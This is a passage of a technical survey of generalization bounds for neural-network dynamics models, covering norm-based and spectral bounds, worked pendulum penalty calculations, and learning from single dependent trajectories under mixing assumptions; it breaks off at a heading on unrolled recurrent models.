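The bounds contain the product of the layers' norms, whichever norm is used. One reason is that a ReLU network computes the same function if every weight in one layer is doubled and every weight in the next is halved. This rescaling preserves the product of the norms but can change their sum.

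Golowich and colleagues give another reason. They consider networks with a weight vector in the first layer and a single number in each later layer. When the product of the layers' norms is limited to $\mu$, these networks compute exactly the same functions as single ReLU units with weight vectors of length at most $\mu$, so their complexity is of order $\mu b/\sqrt n$ at any depth.

For general networks, theorists remove the layers one at a time, from the output inwards, which they call peeling. Removing a layer multiplies the complexity by the limit on that layer's norm. In the older version of the argument, removing the ReLU function costs a further factor of 2 each time, so a network with $D$ layers pays $2^D$. Golowich and colleagues put the Rademacher sum inside an exponential before peeling and take the logarithm afterwards. The factors of 2 then accumulate inside the logarithm, where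 $\ln 2^D$ is only $D\ln 2$, and a free scaling parameter reduces this to a square root. If layer $j$ has a Frobenius norm of at most $\mu_j$, a network with one output satisfies

$$\hat R \;\le\; \frac{b\,\big(\sqrt{2D\ln 2}+1\big)}{\sqrt n}\;\prod_{j=1}^{D}\mu_j .$$

At ten layers, the factor for depth is about 4.7 instead of 1,024.

### The spectral bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, used spectral norms and covering numbers. They replaced the grid of rounded weights with a much shorter list. Any weight matrix is approximately an average of $k$ matrices that each have one nonzero entry, and the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$ whatever the matrix's dimensions. If the weight matrix has $q$ entries, there are $2q$ choices of position and sign for each of the $k$ matrices, so the list has at most $(2q)^k$ members and the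 logarithm of its length is at most $k\ln(2q)$. The number of weights appears only inside the logarithm, and the size of the weights determines how large $k$ must be.

An induction then combines the layers. Let $e_j$ be the error in the output of layer $j$ after replacing the first $j$ matrices with listed ones, and let $\varepsilon_j$ be the error from replacing matrix $j$ alone. In a ReLU network,

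$$e_j \;\le\; \|W_j\|_\sigma\, e_{j-1} + \varepsilon_j ,$$

where $\|W_j\|_\sigma$ is the spectral norm. An error in the first layer passes through every later matrix, and each can stretch it further. The resulting complexity is

$$\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{D}\|W_j\|_\sigma\Big)\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{D}\Big(\frac{\|W_j-W_j^{0}\|_{2,1}}{\|W_j\|_\sigma}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of the rows, and $W_j^0$ is a reference matrix chosen before training, such as zero.

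The theorem concerns classifiers, whose margin on an example is the amount by which the score for the correct label exceeds the highest score for any other label. The error rate on new data is at most the share of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$, plus the complexity times $b/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, up to logarithmic factors. For a dynamics model, which has no margin, the Lipschitz constant of the loss replaces $1/\gamma$.

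Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, once with the true labels and once with random ones. In both runs, the product of spectral norms closely followed the gap between test and training error. It kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing by the margins removed the growth. This measure improves on the parameter count, which is the same in both runs. But they used the bound to compare margin distributions and did not try to obtain a useful limit on the error from it.

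Golowich and colleagues prove that some product of norms is generally unavoidable for classes defined in this way. They also show that limiting only the spectral norms is not enough, because the complexity of that class can grow like the square root of the width. With Frobenius norms they obtain a bound with no explicit dependence on width or depth, but it shrinks at a slower rate, of order $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

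A bound is "size-independent" here only if the product of norms stays fixed as the network grows, a condition that Golowich and colleagues call quite restrictive in practice. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, the product over $D$ layers is $2^D$. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) gives an example in which every matrix has spectral norm 1, with $r$ singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Each Frobenius norm is then $\sqrt r$, and the number of samples that the Frobenius bound requires grows like $r^D$.

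### What work since 2025 has improved

Several recent results reduce the dependence on width, and three of them are worth trying out on the pendulum.

Ledent and colleagues rely on the tendency of training to produce weight matrices of low rank, meaning that each matrix acts on only a few independent directions. For networks of width $H$, depth $D$ and rank $r$, the number of samples their bound requires grows like $HrD^2$, up to logarithms, whereas a parameter count gives $H^2D^2$. Their bounds also cover matrices that are only approximately of low rank, by treating the large singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions) as parameters to count and the small ones through their norm. They say the bounds keep a slight bias towards parameter counting, because some dependence on the input dimension always remains. The bounds give no improvement on the pendulum,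 because a matrix between 7 inputs and 65 hidden units already has a rank of at most 7. They would help in the middle layers of a deeper dynamics model.

Other theorists measure how far training moved the weights from their random starting values, a distance that is often much smaller than the weights themselves. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) had already removed the width from a bound of this type, but only for smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, remove that restriction for networks with one hidden layer. For a single output, their measure is

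$$\kappa = \sum_{j=1}^{H} |v_j|\;\|w_j - w_j^{0}\| ,$$

where $w_j$ holds the weights into hidden unit $j$, $w_j^0$ their starting values and $v_j$ the weight out of the unit. A unit that training left alone adds nothing. If training moves one unit and all outgoing weights equal $1/\sqrt H$, then $\kappa$ is smaller than the product of Frobenius norms by a factor of $\sqrt H$. A separate term in the bound accounts for the random starting weights.

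Lei and Xie trained such networks, with 64 to 262,144 hidden units, to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 (13,007 images) and aeroplanes from cars (10,000 images). With all constants included, their bound stayed below 1 at every width, even for a network with more than 200 million weights. None of the earlier bounds they computed stayed below 1 at every width. Norm-based uniform bounds therefore need not be vacuous for very large networks. Truong (2022), in *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, had already reported non-vacuous bounds for convolutional networks that sort handwritten digits into a few classes.

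These successes do not carry over easily to the pendulum, because they concern classification with few outputs and thousands of independent examples. Going from 13,007 samples to 150 multiplies a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ by 9.3, so the bound would have to be below about 0.11 at 13,007 samples to remain under the ceiling at 150. Predicting six state variables together would increase the bound further.

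Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the product altogether. Their bound is, up to constants and logarithms, the square root of

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{D}(H_j+H_{j-1})\,r_j ,$$

where $H_{j-1}$ and $H_j$ are the numbers of units on either side of layer $j$, and $r_j$ is the effective number of directions that the layer's inputs occupy. They show that it can be exponentially smaller than a bound built on spectral norms. Computing it from the training data alone requires an extra condition, and finding out when that condition holds is an open problem. For the 65-unit pendulum network, the sum is 142 if every layer's inputs occupy a single direction. With the constant set to one, the bound is then 97 per cent of the ceiling. If they occupy six directions, as six state variables would suggest, it is 2.4 times the ceiling, the same as the simple parameter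 count gave.

*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses a different method of proof, but its bound still contains the product of the squared spectral norms of all the layers.

### A theorem for trajectories

Stamouli and colleagues adapted the Frobenius bound to dynamics. As in the pendulum recordings, the system is deterministic and the learner has $n$ independent trajectories of $T$ steps. The standard theorems assume independent samples, but successive states on one trajectory depend on each other. Because the starting states are independent, the $n$ states at any fixed time $t$, one from each trajectory, are also independent. Stamouli and colleagues therefore apply the standard theory separately at each time step and average the results.

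Let the state have $d$ variables and let $\Lambda$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss. For a class $\mathcal F$ of models the penalty is

$$\text{pen}(\mathcal F) = \frac{2\sqrt2\,\Lambda}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\hat R_t(\mathcal F_j),$$

where $\hat R_t(\mathcal F_j)$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class's predictions for state variable $j$, computed on the $n$ states at time $t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class has a training loss and an expected loss that differ by at most

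$$\text{pen}(\mathcal F) + 3C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The factor $1/T$ turns the sum over time into an average, so longer recordings do not reduce the penalty. Fifty steps per trajectory would give the same penalty as five, provided the states stay about the same size. Stamouli and colleagues list a finer analysis of each trajectory as future work.

Their purpose was to choose between models. In structural risk minimisation, the learner defines several classes, such as networks of increasing width, and picks the model with the smallest sum of training loss and penalty. Their theorem guarantees that the chosen model's expected loss is at most that of any other candidate plus twice that candidate's bound, with $\delta$ divided among the classes.

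For neural networks they insert the theorem of Golowich and colleagues for each of the $d$ outputs. The penalty becomes

$$\text{pen} = \Lambda\; d\;\mu^{D}\; a(D)\;\frac{\bar x}{\sqrt n}, \qquad a(D) = 2\sqrt2\,\big(\sqrt{2D\ln2}+1\big).$$

Here $\bar x$ is the typical length of the network's input, including a constant 1 that serves as the bias, and $\mu$ is the largest Frobenius norm among the trained network's layers, rounded up to the next hundredth. Nobody knows that norm before training, so the proof covers every value on a grid up to a preset cap and divides $\delta$ among them, which adds only a logarithmic term to the bound.

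### The pendulum penalty, factor by factor

The experiment used eight ReLU networks trained on the 150 pendulum trajectories. Each had two layers of weights, and their widths ranged from 25 to 95 in steps of 10. Each layer's Frobenius norm was capped at 12. The best network, with 65 hidden units, had an expected loss of about 0.027 on 10,000 fresh trajectories. The loss cannot exceed 8, but the sum of training loss and penalty was between about 75 and 85 for all eight networks.

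The Lipschitz constant of the Euclidean distance is 1, and the remaining factors multiply as follows.

| Factor | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Output dimension $d$ | 6 | one complexity for each state variable |
| Depth constant $a(2)$ | 7.5 | 2 from symmetrisation, $\sqrt2$ from removing the loss, 2.7 from peeling two layers |
| $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.082 | 150 independent trajectories |
| Squared weight norm times input length, $\mu^2\bar x$ | 20 to 23 | the trained network and its data |

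The first three factors come to 3.7. The last row is inferred from the plotted totals, because Stamouli and colleagues do not print the learned norms. The input length $\bar x$ is at least 1, because of the bias, and at most about 4.1, so the largest layer norm is between 2.2 and 4.8, well under the cap. Using the cap in the formula would have given a penalty above 500.

The plotted totals leave out the confidence term, which the guarantee also needs. The grid has 1,200 values, so at 95 per cent confidence the term is

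$$3 \times 8 \times \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4 \times 1200/0.05)}{300}} \approx 4.7 .$$

This alone is more than half the ceiling and over 170 times the loss of the best network. Even with the penalty set to zero, the bound would be of little use.

The penalty shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$ in the number of trajectories $n$. With the norms held fixed, a penalty of 80 falls to 8 at about 15,000 trajectories. It falls to 0.027 at about 1.3 billion, which is ten years of continuous motion at a quarter of a second each. Weight norms tend to grow with the amount of training data, so holding them fixed is a generous assumption.

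Oversized networks do not explain these results. The eight networks have between about 340 and 1,250 weights, and the 750 recorded transitions supply 4,500 target values, although they come from only 150 independent trajectories. For networks this small, a penalty based on the size of the weights is larger than one based on their number. The covering-number penalty for the 65-unit network was about 56, while the norm-based penalties here are 75 or more. If the norms stayed the same as the network widened, the norm-based penalty would become smaller than the covering-number penalty at roughly 130 hidden units.

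Some of the excess arises because the proof bounds each of the six outputs using the norm of the entire last layer, although the outputs share that norm. Bounding them together replaces the factor of 6 with about its square root, which lowers a bound of 80 to about 33, still four times the ceiling.

The norm also depends on the state dimension. A network that copies its input predicts that the pendulum will not move. For any two-layer ReLU network that copies $d$ variables, the product of the two Frobenius norms is at least $d$. At any input, the two weight matrices, restricted to the active units, must multiply to the identity. The identity has trace $d$, and the trace of a product of two matrices cannot exceed the product of their Frobenius norms. So $\mu^2$ is at least 6 for the copying network, and its penalty at 150 trajectories is at least 22, although it has learned nothing about pendulums.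 In this formula, the smallest possible penalty for copying grows like $d^2$.

Engineers can avoid this floor by training the network to predict the change in the state and adding the current state afterwards. The fixed copying part then adds nothing to the bound, for the same reason that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky suggest the identity as the reference matrix for residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input. The other factors in the bound remain.

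### A kernel model of the double pendulum

Their other experiment avoids the product of layers by using a kernel method, which predicts each state variable as a weighted sum of the current state's similarities to the recorded states. The similarity of two states is $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$, and each of the eight classes has its own value of $\gamma$, from 0.00001 to 10. The system is a double pendulum with four state variables. Its state norm is at most 2.2, so the loss is at most 4.4. The data are 140 trajectories of 5 steps.

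Every state has similarity 1 to itself, so the penalty reduces to $2\sqrt2 \times 4 \times \mu/\sqrt{140}$, or $0.96\mu$, where $\mu$ is now a norm that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Training loss plus penalty came to about 6, so the learned norm was also about 6, below the cap of 20. The confidence term adds about 2.7. The best model, at $\gamma = 1$, had an expected loss of about 0.006.

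This bound is also vacuous, but only narrowly. The penalty alone would drop below the ceiling at about 260 trajectories. Reducing it to the size of the actual loss would take about 140 million, because the penalty is a thousand times too large and shrinks only with the square root of the number of trajectories.

### A vacuous bound that picked the right width

Stamouli and colleagues concede that their bounds are too loose to estimate the error, but argue for using them to compare models. This worked in both experiments. As the networks widened, the training loss kept falling up to a width of 95 units, while the expected loss was lowest at 65 and then rose. The sum of training loss and penalty was also lowest at 65. It rose and fell with the expected loss at every width except 45, where the expected loss rose negligibly. In the kernel experiment, the sum and the expected loss were both lowest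 at $\gamma = 1$, while the training loss again kept falling.

The penalty therefore added information beyond the training loss, and for the networks this was almost entirely the weight norm. All eight networks had the same depth, output dimension and data, so their penalties differed only through $\mu$. A step of 0.01 in $\mu$ changes the penalty by at least 0.3, while the eight training losses differed by only about 0.02. Choosing the smallest bound therefore meant choosing the network whose largest layer norm was smallest, regardless of how well it fit the data.

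That rule worked for eight networks on one dataset, but it may not be reliable. Doubling the weights in one layer and halving them in the other leaves every prediction unchanged, but if the two layers started with equal norms, it also doubles $\mu$ and quadruples the penalty. The ranking of the models can therefore change even though their predictions do not. Comparing networks of different depths is riskier still. If every layer has a norm of 4, a three-layer network gets a penalty about 4.6 times that of a two-layer one, which would outweigh any difference in accuracy.

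The theorem does not explain the success either, because it guarantees only that the chosen model's expected loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most twice the bound. That margin is more than 150, while the loss cannot exceed 8. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) cites other comparisons of trained networks in which norm-based bounds were sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation. In those cases, choosing by the smallest bound would have favoured models that generalised worse.

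## What changes when the data are one long trajectory?

Stamouli and colleagues could treat their recordings as independent because they restarted the pendulum 150 times. Engineers more often record one machine running for hours. If only restarts count as samples, that recording is a single sample, and the penalty even for one fixed network is about 9.8, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 8.

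A long recording counts as more than one independent sample if the influence of past states fades over time. Older proofs calculate the effective number of samples by dividing the number of time steps by the time this influence takes to fade. Work since 2018 avoids most of that reduction for models that predict the next state, but its assumptions hold only partly for deep networks.

### How dependence breaks the proof

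Let the system be $x_{t+1} = f_\star(x_t) + w_t$, where $f_\star$ is the true dynamics and $w_t$ is mean-zero noise drawn anew at each step. The recording $x_0, \dots, x_T$ contains $T$ transitions, and the target of each is the input of the next.

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent losses, but nearby losses on one trajectory are correlated. A drone that spends ten minutes in an unusual wind produces thousands of consecutive unrepresentative transitions, and their errors do not cancel as independent errors would.

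Symmetrisation also fails, because it relies on swapping a recorded sample with its ghost sample, an independent copy, without changing the joint probabilities. If the state at step 40 is swapped, the state at step 41 no longer follows from the one before it. The system could not have produced that sequence, so the swap changes the probabilities. Ziemann and colleagues had to avoid symmetrisation in their 2022 analysis of single trajectories.

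Textbook regression also assumes that the noise in the targets is unrelated to the inputs, but here the noise $w_{40}$ is part of $x_{41}$ and, through it, affects every later input.

### Counting blocks instead of steps

The usual remedy relies on mixing. A system mixes if its state distribution approaches the same long-run distribution from every starting state. The mixing time $\tau$ is the number of steps after which the two distributions are within a total variation distance of 1/4, wherever the system started. In the one-variable system $x_{t+1} = a x_t + w_t$, the effect of a disturbance shrinks by the factor $a$ at each step, and the mixing time is roughly $1/(1-a)$, or about 500 steps when $a = 0.998$.

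Blocking turns this forgetting into a sample count.

1. Cut the $T$ steps into consecutive blocks of $k$ steps.
2. Keep every other block. Gaps of $k$ steps now separate the kept blocks, so for large $k$ they are nearly independent. Treating them as exactly independent adds at most about $(T/k)\,\beta(k)$ to the failure probability. Here $\beta(k)$ measures how much knowing the past still changes the distribution of the state $k$ steps later, in total variation.
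3. Apply the standard theorem with the average loss of each block as one sample, then do the same for the blocks left out.

Splitting a trajectory of $T$ steps into blocks about one mixing time $\tau$ long gives about $T/\tau$ effectively independent samples. A recording of 100,000 steps with a mixing time of 500 steps therefore gives about 200. For one fixed network and a loss ceiling of 8, the penalty rises from 0.03 to 0.69. For a network with 860 weights, the parameter-counting estimate $\sqrt{p/n}$ rises from 9 per cent of the ceiling to 2.1 times the ceiling, so dependence alone makes the bound vacuous. Getting back to 9 per cent would take 50 million steps, or 29 days of recording at 20 steps a second.

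The real count is lower, because the gap must be longer than one mixing time. If $\beta(k) = e^{-k/500}$, the extra failure probability at $k = 500$ is 200 times 0.37, far above 1. Reducing that probability to 0.05 requires blocks of about 3,200 steps, and only 31 fit into the recording. The penalty for a fixed network is then about 1.8.

An engineer would also have to know the mixing time. Jain, Nagaraj and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal Offline and Streaming Algorithms for Learning Non-Linear Dynamical Systems*, describe estimating an upper bound on the relevant quantity from the data alone as an open question. A system without noise does not mix at all in this sense. Once one state of the triple pendulum is known, every later state is determined, so $\beta(k)$ stays at its maximum and blocking gives at most one sample per restart.

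For some systems, dividing the number of steps by the mixing time gives the right effective sample size. If a machine holds each state for 500 steps and then jumps to a random new one, 100,000 steps contain only 200 different states. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the worst case that blocking assumes, in which the recording repeats every data point $k$ times. A noisy dynamical system is rarely like that, because each step contains a new disturbance.

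### Why fresh noise helps

A model fitted by least squares can go wrong by fitting the noise, or because the trajectory never visited the states where the model is bad. Only the second problem has to do with mixing, as a short calculation in Foster, Rakhlin and Sarkar (2020), *Learning nonlinear dynamical systems from a single trajectory*, makes clear. Suppose the class contains $f_\star$. The fitted model $\hat f$ has a training loss no higher than that of $f_\star$, and expanding the squares gives

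$$\sum_{t}\lVert \hat f(x_t) - f_\star(x_t)\rVert^2 \;\le\; 2\sum_{t}\big\langle w_t,\; \hat f(x_t) - f_\star(x_t)\big\rangle .$$

The left side is the model's error against the truth on the visited states. The right side measures how well that error lines up with the noise. For any fixed candidate $f$ in place of $\hat f$, each term on the right has mean zero given the past, because $w_t$ is drawn after the system reaches $x_t$. Such terms form a martingale difference sequence, and their sums behave much like sums of independent terms. The noise therefore takes the place of the random signs in Rademacher complexity, and no ghost sample is needed.

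The error on visited states is thus controlled even if the system never mixes. Extending this control to new states from the same distribution requires the recording to cover that distribution well enough, and slow mixing can reduce its coverage.

### Linear systems: slower can be easier

For linear systems the harm disappears. Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018) study $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + w_t$ in *Learning Without Mixing*, with a fully observed state and independent Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. They estimate $A$ by least squares from one trajectory, and their guarantee covers every matrix whose eigenvalues are at most 1 in absolute value. This includes systems with an eigenvalue of absolute value exactly 1, which never converge to a stationary distribution.

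With one state variable and $a$ safely below 1, the error in the estimated coefficient is of order $\sqrt{(1-a)/T}$, up to a factor for the confidence level. As $a$ approaches 1, the system mixes more slowly but the estimate improves, because disturbances accumulate and the state becomes large compared with the noise of a single step. With $a = 0.998$ and 100,000 steps, the error is about 0.00014. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) gives the rate that a naive mixing argument would produce, in which the squared error scales with $1/(1-a)$ instead of $1-a$. The error would then be 0.07, 500 times as large.

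The coefficient is estimated more accurately when the system is slow, but one-step prediction does not improve. The average squared state is of order $1/(1-a)$ times the noise variance, which cancels the factor $1-a$ in the squared error of the coefficient. The squared prediction error from the error in the coefficient is therefore of order (noise variance)$/T$ whether the system is fast or slow. For one-step prediction, the 100,000 steps are about as informative as 100,000 independent samples.

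With $d$ state variables, the squared prediction error is of order $d^2/T$ times the noise variance, where $d^2$ is the number of entries in $A$. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* extends learning without mixing to linear models that predict from the last $q$ states and so have $q$ times as many entries. Even the best error bounds for linear systems still grow with the number of parameters.

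### One layer with a known nonlinearity

The next harder case is $x_{t+1} = \sigma(Ax_t) + w_t$, a one-layer network where $\sigma$ is known and acts on each coordinate, so only $A$ has to be learned. The least-squares problem is no longer convex. Foster and colleagues follow the gradient with the derivative of $\sigma$ left out, which gives a provably efficient algorithm. If the slope of $\sigma$ is always at least some positive constant, the squared error in $A$ is of order $d^2/T$ times $1/(1-\rho)$, which is again the mixing time. Here $\rho < 1$ measures how slowly the system returns to rest.

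They also need the system to be stable, which is harder to check than in the linear case. Take the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ -1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$ has only zero eigenvalues, and the linear system $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$ reaches zero within two steps from any start. If a ReLU follows $A$ at each step, the state $(1, 0)$ never changes, because $A$ maps it to $(1, -1)$ and the ReLU maps that back to $(1, 0)$.

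Jain and colleagues removed the mixing time from the error while keeping the minimum-slope condition. With six variables, a mixing time of 500 and 100,000 steps, this reduces the error scaling from $d^2\tau/T = 0.18$ to $d^2/T = 0.00036$. Their offline method works even if the system does not mix within the recording. For streaming data, ordinary stochastic gradient descent does poorly because the noise in one target reappears in the next input. Their streaming method collects the data in buffers, processes each buffer backwards in time and leaves small gaps between buffers. In a simulation with five variables and 100,000 steps, using buffers of 240 and gaps of 10, a single pass nearly matched the offline methods.

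The minimum-slope condition excludes the plain ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs. For the ReLU, Jain and colleagues prove that every method needs a number of samples exponential in $d$ to recover $A$, even when the system forgets its past within a few steps. In their construction, one unit is off almost all the time, so the recording shows only noise in that coordinate and contains almost no information about the unit's weights. A dynamics model does not need the right weights to predict well, though, and a unit that is almost always off hardly affects the average one-step error. The result therefore matters much less for prediction on the recorded distribution than for identifying the system. Jain and colleagues leave the prediction problem open.

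### General classes, and mixing as an entry fee

For general classes of functions, Ziemann and colleagues replaced symmetrisation with an argument about how much information the trained model can contain about its training recording, which is limited by the logarithm of the covering number. This gives a rate of $T^{-1/(2+q)}$, where $q$ is the exponent of the log-covering number, but one of the two terms in the bound has $T/\tau$ in place of $T$. For functions with several derivatives, $q$ is the input dimension divided by the number of derivatives, so the rate still gets slower as the input dimension grows.

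Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, moved the mixing time out of the main term. Their theorem covers least squares over a class that contains $f_\star$ and whose members differ from it by at most $B$. In simplified notation, it bounds the expected squared error by

$$8M_T \;+\; r^2 \;+\; B^2\,N_r\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{T\,r^{4-2\alpha}}{8\,K\,G^2}\Big).$$

The term $M_T$ is the error from fitting noise, and mixing does not affect it. We choose the tolerance $r$ so that $r^2$ is no larger than $M_T$. The last term accounts for the chance that a bad model fits the data well because the trajectory missed the regions where that model predicts poorly. In this term, $N_r$ is a covering number at a scale proportional to $r$, and $G$ measures dependence in the data. $G$ is 1 for independent data and grows with the mixing time. The last term shrinks exponentially in $T$, so it becomes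 negligible after an initial stretch of data called the burn-in. After that, the error falls as if all $T$ steps were independent.

The numbers $K$ and $\alpha$ come from a condition that links fourth and second moments. For $g = f - f_\star$, the error of a candidate model,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{average of } \lVert g(x_t)\rVert^4\big] \;\le\; K\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\text{average of } \lVert g(x_t)\rVert^2\big]\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

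This condition limits how much a model can concentrate its errors on rare states. A model that is wrong by the same amount on 1 per cent of states, and right elsewhere, satisfies the condition with $\alpha = 2$ only if $K$ is at least 100. Boundedness alone gives $\alpha = 1$, and then the mixing time returns to the main term.

Ziemann and Tu checked the prediction on a simulated one-layer system with 25 variables and a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. They compared a model trained on one trajectory with one trained on independent samples from the same distributions. The ratio of the two errors approached 1 as the trajectory got longer, but systems that mixed more slowly needed longer trajectories to get close to 1.

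For networks, the burn-in can be very long. Suppose that $\alpha = 2$ and $K = 1$, which is a favourable case, and that $G^2$ is only 500, although it can be of the order of the mixing time squared when the mixing time is 500. The 65-unit pendulum network had a log-covering number of about 14,000 at a tolerance of 0.1, so the exponential starts to outweigh the covering number at $8 \times 500 \times 14{,}000$, or 56 million, steps. Recording that many steps continuously at 20 steps a second would take a month. With $K = 100$, the recording would take nine years.

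### The 2024 result without realisability

The results in the last two subsections all assume realisability, meaning that the class contains the true dynamics. Ziemann and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2024 by fixing a weakness in the blocking argument. The loss of sample size comes partly from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the largest possible value of a block's sum, $k$ times the ceiling. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of the sum. If the terms in a block are uncorrelated, the variance grows only in proportion to $k$, and the main term of the bound is the same as for independent data. The block length still appears in a second term, of order $k/T$.

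That second term can still dominate. For a fixed network whose losses have a standard deviation of 0.03, an upper bound of 8, and no correlation within blocks of 500 steps, the main term is about 0.0003 after 100,000 steps, while the second term is about 0.16. The second term drops below 0.03 only after about 530,000 steps.

Making this work for a whole class takes a condition similar to the moment condition of Ziemann and Tu, and data that are already in their long-run distribution. For a class with $p$ parameters, the squared distance from the best model in the class is then of order

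$$V\,\frac{p + \ln(1/\delta)}{T}$$

after the burn-in. $V$ is a variance that includes whatever correlation remains between the model's residuals, and it can be as large as the block length times its value for independent data. So the theorem charges for dependence only where dependence really adds variance. The burn-in is again long. For linear regression with bounded data it grows like $k^2 d$, and with six variables and blocks of 3,200 steps that comes to more than 60 million steps before constants.

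### Which assumptions does a deep network meet?

All of these results require the recording to contain the full state.

| Result | Systems | Noise | Must the class contain the truth? | Effect of slow mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simchowitz and colleagues | linear, not unstable | independent, Gaussian | yes | none on prediction |
| Foster and colleagues | one layer, known nonlinearity, stable | independent, light tails | yes | multiplies the error |
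| Jain and colleagues, offline | one layer, known nonlinearity with a minimum slope | independent, light tails | yes | at most logarithmic |
| Ziemann and colleagues, 2022 | general | mean zero given the past, light tails | yes | multiplies part of the error |
| Ziemann and Tu | general, with the moment condition | mean zero given the past | yes | longer burn-in |
| Ziemann and colleagues, 2024 | general, with a similar condition | may be correlated | no, if the class is convex | longer burn-in, larger variance |

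A deep network easily meets the boundedness requirement, since an engineer can clip its output. Whether its input contains the full state depends on the machine. The drone's 18 numbers nearly do, but a camera image does not show velocities, and models that make up for this carry a hidden state from step to step. The noise condition is doubtful in practice, because a gust lasts for many steps. The disturbance at one step then helps to predict the next, so the next disturbance does not have zero mean given the past.

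Strictly speaking, realisability fails because no ReLU network of fixed size computes a pendulum's equations of motion exactly. A wider network comes closer but has a larger complexity term. Ziemann and Tu cite a lower bound by Nagaraj and colleagues for linear regression, which shows that the division by the mixing time is unavoidable in the worst case when the class does not contain the truth. The 2024 theorem allows the truth to lie outside the class only if the class is convex, which excludes networks of a fixed width. According to the paper, a modified estimator would remove this restriction, but that estimator does not simply minimise the training loss. Like the fast rate for independent data, the theorems also require training to find the minimum.

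The moment condition holds for networks in a weak form. A network with bounded weights is Lipschitz, so if its error is large at one state it is still large nearby. If the recorded states spread over a whole region of $d$ dimensions, the volume of that neighbourhood gives the condition with $\alpha = 1 + 2/(d+2)$. This is 1.25 for the pendulum's six variables and 1.08 for the drone's 22 inputs, only just above the 1 that the theorem requires. The full rate requires $r^2$ of order $p/T$, which makes the burn-in grow like $G^2$ raised to the power $1/(\alpha-1)$. This exponent is 4 for the pendulum and 12 for the drone, so the theorem applies, but nobody will record that much data. A sharper argument for the networks that training finds might do much better.

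### Ergodic systems in 2026

The 2024 result also assumes that the recording begins in the long-run distribution, which is rarely the case. Kachaiev, Villa and Rosasco (2026), in *Learning ergodic dynamical systems from a finite trajectory*, allow any starting state. They assume uniform geometric ergodicity, meaning that from every start, the distance to the long-run distribution shrinks at least as fast as $c\rho^t$ for a constant $c$ and some $\rho < 1$. They measure error over that distribution. Their models are weighted sums of fixed features, fitted by least squares with a penalty on the size of the weights. If the features are rich enough and the penalty shrinks slowly enough as the recording grows, the one-step error goes to zero with probability 1. They also derive bounds for finite recordings. The model class need not contain the true dynamics, but it must be able to approximate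 them arbitrarily closely. A deep network, however, learns its features from the same recording, so the result would cover only a last layer trained on features fixed beforehand.

One of their examples suggests that mixing time can grow with dimension. The next state is a bounded function of the current one plus Gaussian noise, and $a$ is the largest size of that function divided by the noise level. Their estimate of $1/(1-\rho)$, which stands in for the mixing time, is about $2.5\,a\,e^{a^2/2}$ for one variable and about $e^{a\sqrt d + a^2/2}$ for a large number $d$ of variables. With $a = 2$, the estimate is 37 steps for one variable and roughly 36,000 for 18. These figures are worst cases over all functions with the same bound, and a strongly stable machine can forget its past state much faster. But an engineer who knows only that the dynamics are bounded would have to use them, and in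 a machine with little noise $a$ is far larger than 2.

### The complexity term that remains

If the burn-in is over and every assumption holds, the squared error for a class with $p$ parameters is of order $\sigma^2 p/T$, up to logarithms, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. This improves on the parameter-counting bound for independent data in one respect, because the noise level replaces the loss ceiling. With 860 weights and 100,000 steps, the typical error would be about 9 per cent of the noise in one step.

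A network with ten million weights trained on the same recording would have a bound of ten times the noise, even if the steps were independent.

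## Why do bounds for models unrolled over time grow with the horizon?

The bounds so far concern the error of a single step. Many dynamics models are instead trained by running them for many steps and comparing their later predictions with the recording. The predictions of two nearly identical models can diverge widely over a long run, so the class contains more distinguishable functions as the horizon grows. Many of the bounds grow exponentially with the horizon. They stop growing if the influence of past states on the model decays at a fixed rate, but many real machines lack this property.

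Three kinds of model matter here. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the previous hidden state and the newest input. A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, works in continuous time. Its network gives the rate of change of the state, and a numerical solver follows that rate from the starting state to the end of the run. A state-space model is a linear recurrence,

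$$x_k = A x_{k-1} + B u_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + D u_k,$$

with input $u_k$, hidden state $x_k$ and output $y_k$. Deep versions stack several of these with nonlinear functions in between. In most of the theory one sample is a whole run, so $n$ counts independent runs, not steps.

### How a small change in the weights grows

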